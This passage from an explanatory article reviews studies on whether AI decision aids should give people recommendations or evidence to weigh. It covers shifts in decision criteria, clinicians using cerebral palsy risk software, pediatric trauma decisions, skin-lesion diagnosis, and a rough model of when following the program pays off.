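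In the experiment, neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the five groups, but the criterion did:

| Help from the AI | Criterion, compared with no help |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation and tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Evidence to explore, no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

People given a recommendation therefore needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, and adding an explanation seems to have lowered their standard further. Letting them explore alternatives as well didn't restore the standard. The groups given a recommendation, alone or with an explanation, also lowered their standard between the training puzzles and the test.

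This is good evidence that recommendations change people's standards, but weaker evidence that hypothesis-driven support doesn't change them. Each figure had a standard error of 0.06, so the difference between −0.19 and −0.09 could easily be due to chance.

It's also unclear whether the change was for the worse. The estimated baseline criterion was 1.16, so people leaned strongly towards saying no, and even the largest shift left them at 0.82. If themes were present in half the puzzles and false alarms and misses were equally bad, the best criterion would be zero, and the recommendations moved people towards it. A detective should have a high criterion because false accusations are harmful, but a doctor looking for cancer may want a low one. McNulty (2026) reports in *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* that clinicians accepted more false alarms than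 the AI did to miss fewer cancers.

Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible to the shift as novices, because people who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but did not differ in their criterion. But the participants were members of the public, so this is weak evidence about professional investigators.

### Two studies with clinicians

A Norwegian hospital came to something like Miller's proposal by trial and error. For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) followed a team for 18 months as it developed software that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The team expected clinicians to want a technical explanation of the model, but when it asked them, they couldn't say what they needed. It then showed three clinicians the software's estimates for nine infants, each time after they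 had decided on the infant's further treatment.

For the second infant, the software put the risk at 1%, while the clinicians were slightly worried. One asked whether she could see what the model's estimate was based on. The developers then added a graph of the estimated risk in each five-second stretch of video, so clinicians could replay the parts with the highest risk. With the third infant, the clinicians replayed the last 30 seconds and found a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence if there are no other signs.

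The eighth infant was the best test, because the software gave a risk of 76% and the clinicians thought the risk was low. One of them asked, "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and assessed the infant's movements further, and the infant did poorly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to monitor the infant more closely.

Sporsem and colleagues interpret the clinicians' use of the software as evaluative AI, which is only partly right. The clinicians saw a prediction, and the graph didn't give evidence for and against it. But they had formed their own view first, and the software directed them to video they knew how to judge. The study shows they were willing to use the software this way, but not that it made their decisions more accurate. Clinicians can usually make a confident diagnosis only when a child is one or two years old.

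Emergency medicine falls outside the limits Miller set, and a recommendation may be useful there. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 doctors and other clinicians 12 simulated cases of badly injured children. The clinicians had about two minutes per case to decide, among other things, whether the child needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. They handled some cases without help, some with a display that collected the child's vital signs and examination results, and some with a display that also made recommendations, 75% of which were right.

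The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with information and recommendations as with no help (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With information alone, they were 1.26 times as high as with no help, a difference that could be due to chance (0.79 to 1.98). The odds were 1.44 times as high with information and recommendations as with information alone, but this result was also inconclusive (0.96 to 2.14).

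The recommendations probably don't explain the whole benefit, because they appeared only at the end of each case, and clinicians moved on before seeing about a third of them. When clinicians settled on an answer before the end, they were right 64% of the time in cases that ended with a recommendation and 55% of the time in cases with information alone, although the two displays were identical until then. The information display also wasn't quite what Miller proposes, since it listed findings without showing which treatment they supported.

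### More work for the user

Miller admits that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too. He hopes they will pay more attention if they control which options they examine, but he expects many to prefer a design that takes less effort, even if they make worse decisions with it.

Studies disagree on whether people take longer when they get evidence instead of recommendations. Le and colleagues found no difference, but in Benk and Miller's study, people who explored evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, while those who had only a recommendation took 28.9 seconds. The first group spent two-thirds more time and was not significantly more accurate. A doctor who makes one difficult diagnosis a day could easily spare the extra time, but someone who checks hundreds of files a day probably couldn't.

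People do look at evidence when it is easy to reach. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, from November 2026, participants checked an AI system's verdicts on factual claims and could open the source documents beside them. About two-thirds of participants opened every document. When participants used the documents, they relied less on the AI's advice and were more confident in their decisions.

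### Evidence from the same program

Prudence can mislead people as badly as Bluster if the evidence is wrong. Source documents exist whether or not the AI is right about them, but weights of evidence come from the model. In the house-price experiment, a single model produced both the answers and the weights, so hiding its answer didn't remove its mistakes. When every weight pointed to a medium price, participants could easily infer the model's answer.

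The problem is harder with photographs, because the program also has to determine what counts as a finding. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Evaluative AI*, built a working version of the skin-lesion screen, in which a doctor selects one of seven diagnoses and sees which parts of the image support it. One version names the findings, for example "regular pigmentation". The other finds its own patterns, labels them "Feature 1", "Feature 2" and so on, and shows similar images as examples. The doctor then has to work out what each pattern is before judging whether it matters. The researchers showed that the system classified lesions about as accurately as the neural networks it was built from, but left testing with doctors for future work.

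Some developers use language models to write the evidence for and against each option, but these models can invent evidence. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) want to make such evidence easier to dispute. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, they propose a network of arguments, each with a starting weight between 0 and 1. Symptoms support or attack diagnoses, and diagnoses support or attack treatments. In their example, antivirals and antibiotics tie at 0.40 and a bronchodilator comes last at 0.31. A doctor who distrusts a test result could lower its weight and see whether the ranking of treatments changes.

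They say that explanations taken from such a network are faithful by definition. The explanations do show accurately how the ranking follows from the arguments, but if a symptom were invented, the network would still give a faithful explanation of a wrong ranking. Ranking the options also brings back some of what Miller wanted to avoid. He warned in 2023 that people may fixate on the most likely option if a program shows how probable each one is. They may also fixate on the top option in a ranking.

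### When it is better to follow the program

The program in the house-price experiment was wrong half the time, which favours any design that makes people follow it less. Suppose it were right a share a of the time and people's reliance stayed the same. Even if everyone who avoided a wrong answer chose the right one, their accuracy would be

with a recommendation: 0.822a + 0.261(1 − a)

with evidence for every price: 0.756a + 0.467(1 − a)

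People would be right more often with the evidence than with a recommendation only if the program's accuracy is below about 76%. With a program that is right 90% of the time, they would be right 77% of the time with a recommendation and 73% with the evidence, and always following the program would beat both. This is only a rough guide, because people would probably rely more on a better program, but it shows how much the result depends on the program's accuracy.

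The user's ability also matters. In the skin-lesion study that McNulty describes, dermatologists with more than ten years' experience chose the right diagnosis 74.2% of the time, and the best AI model 72.2%. HealthDay's *Performance of AI Human Readers Compared for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2026) reports that the model did better than readers with less than three years' experience. A specialist has good reason to want evidence she can weigh for herself. A beginner who can't tell when the model is wrong would do better, on average, to accept its answer.

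MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes an August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* which found that AI did better than people when signs of disease were subtle, while people did better when an image had atypical features. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that clinicians did best when they saw the prediction without any explanation. The study's findings suggest asking users for their own hypothesis before they see the AI's output. The AI would then open with a question, as Prudence does, but respond as Bluster does.

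Always following the program might also stop beginners from becoming experts. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people making nutrition decisions learned more when an AI gave them explanations without recommendations than when they had no help. They learned nothing extra when the AI gave a recommendation after they had decided. A hospital might therefore give trainees evidence on practice cases, where a mistake harms nobody, and recommendations when they treat patients.
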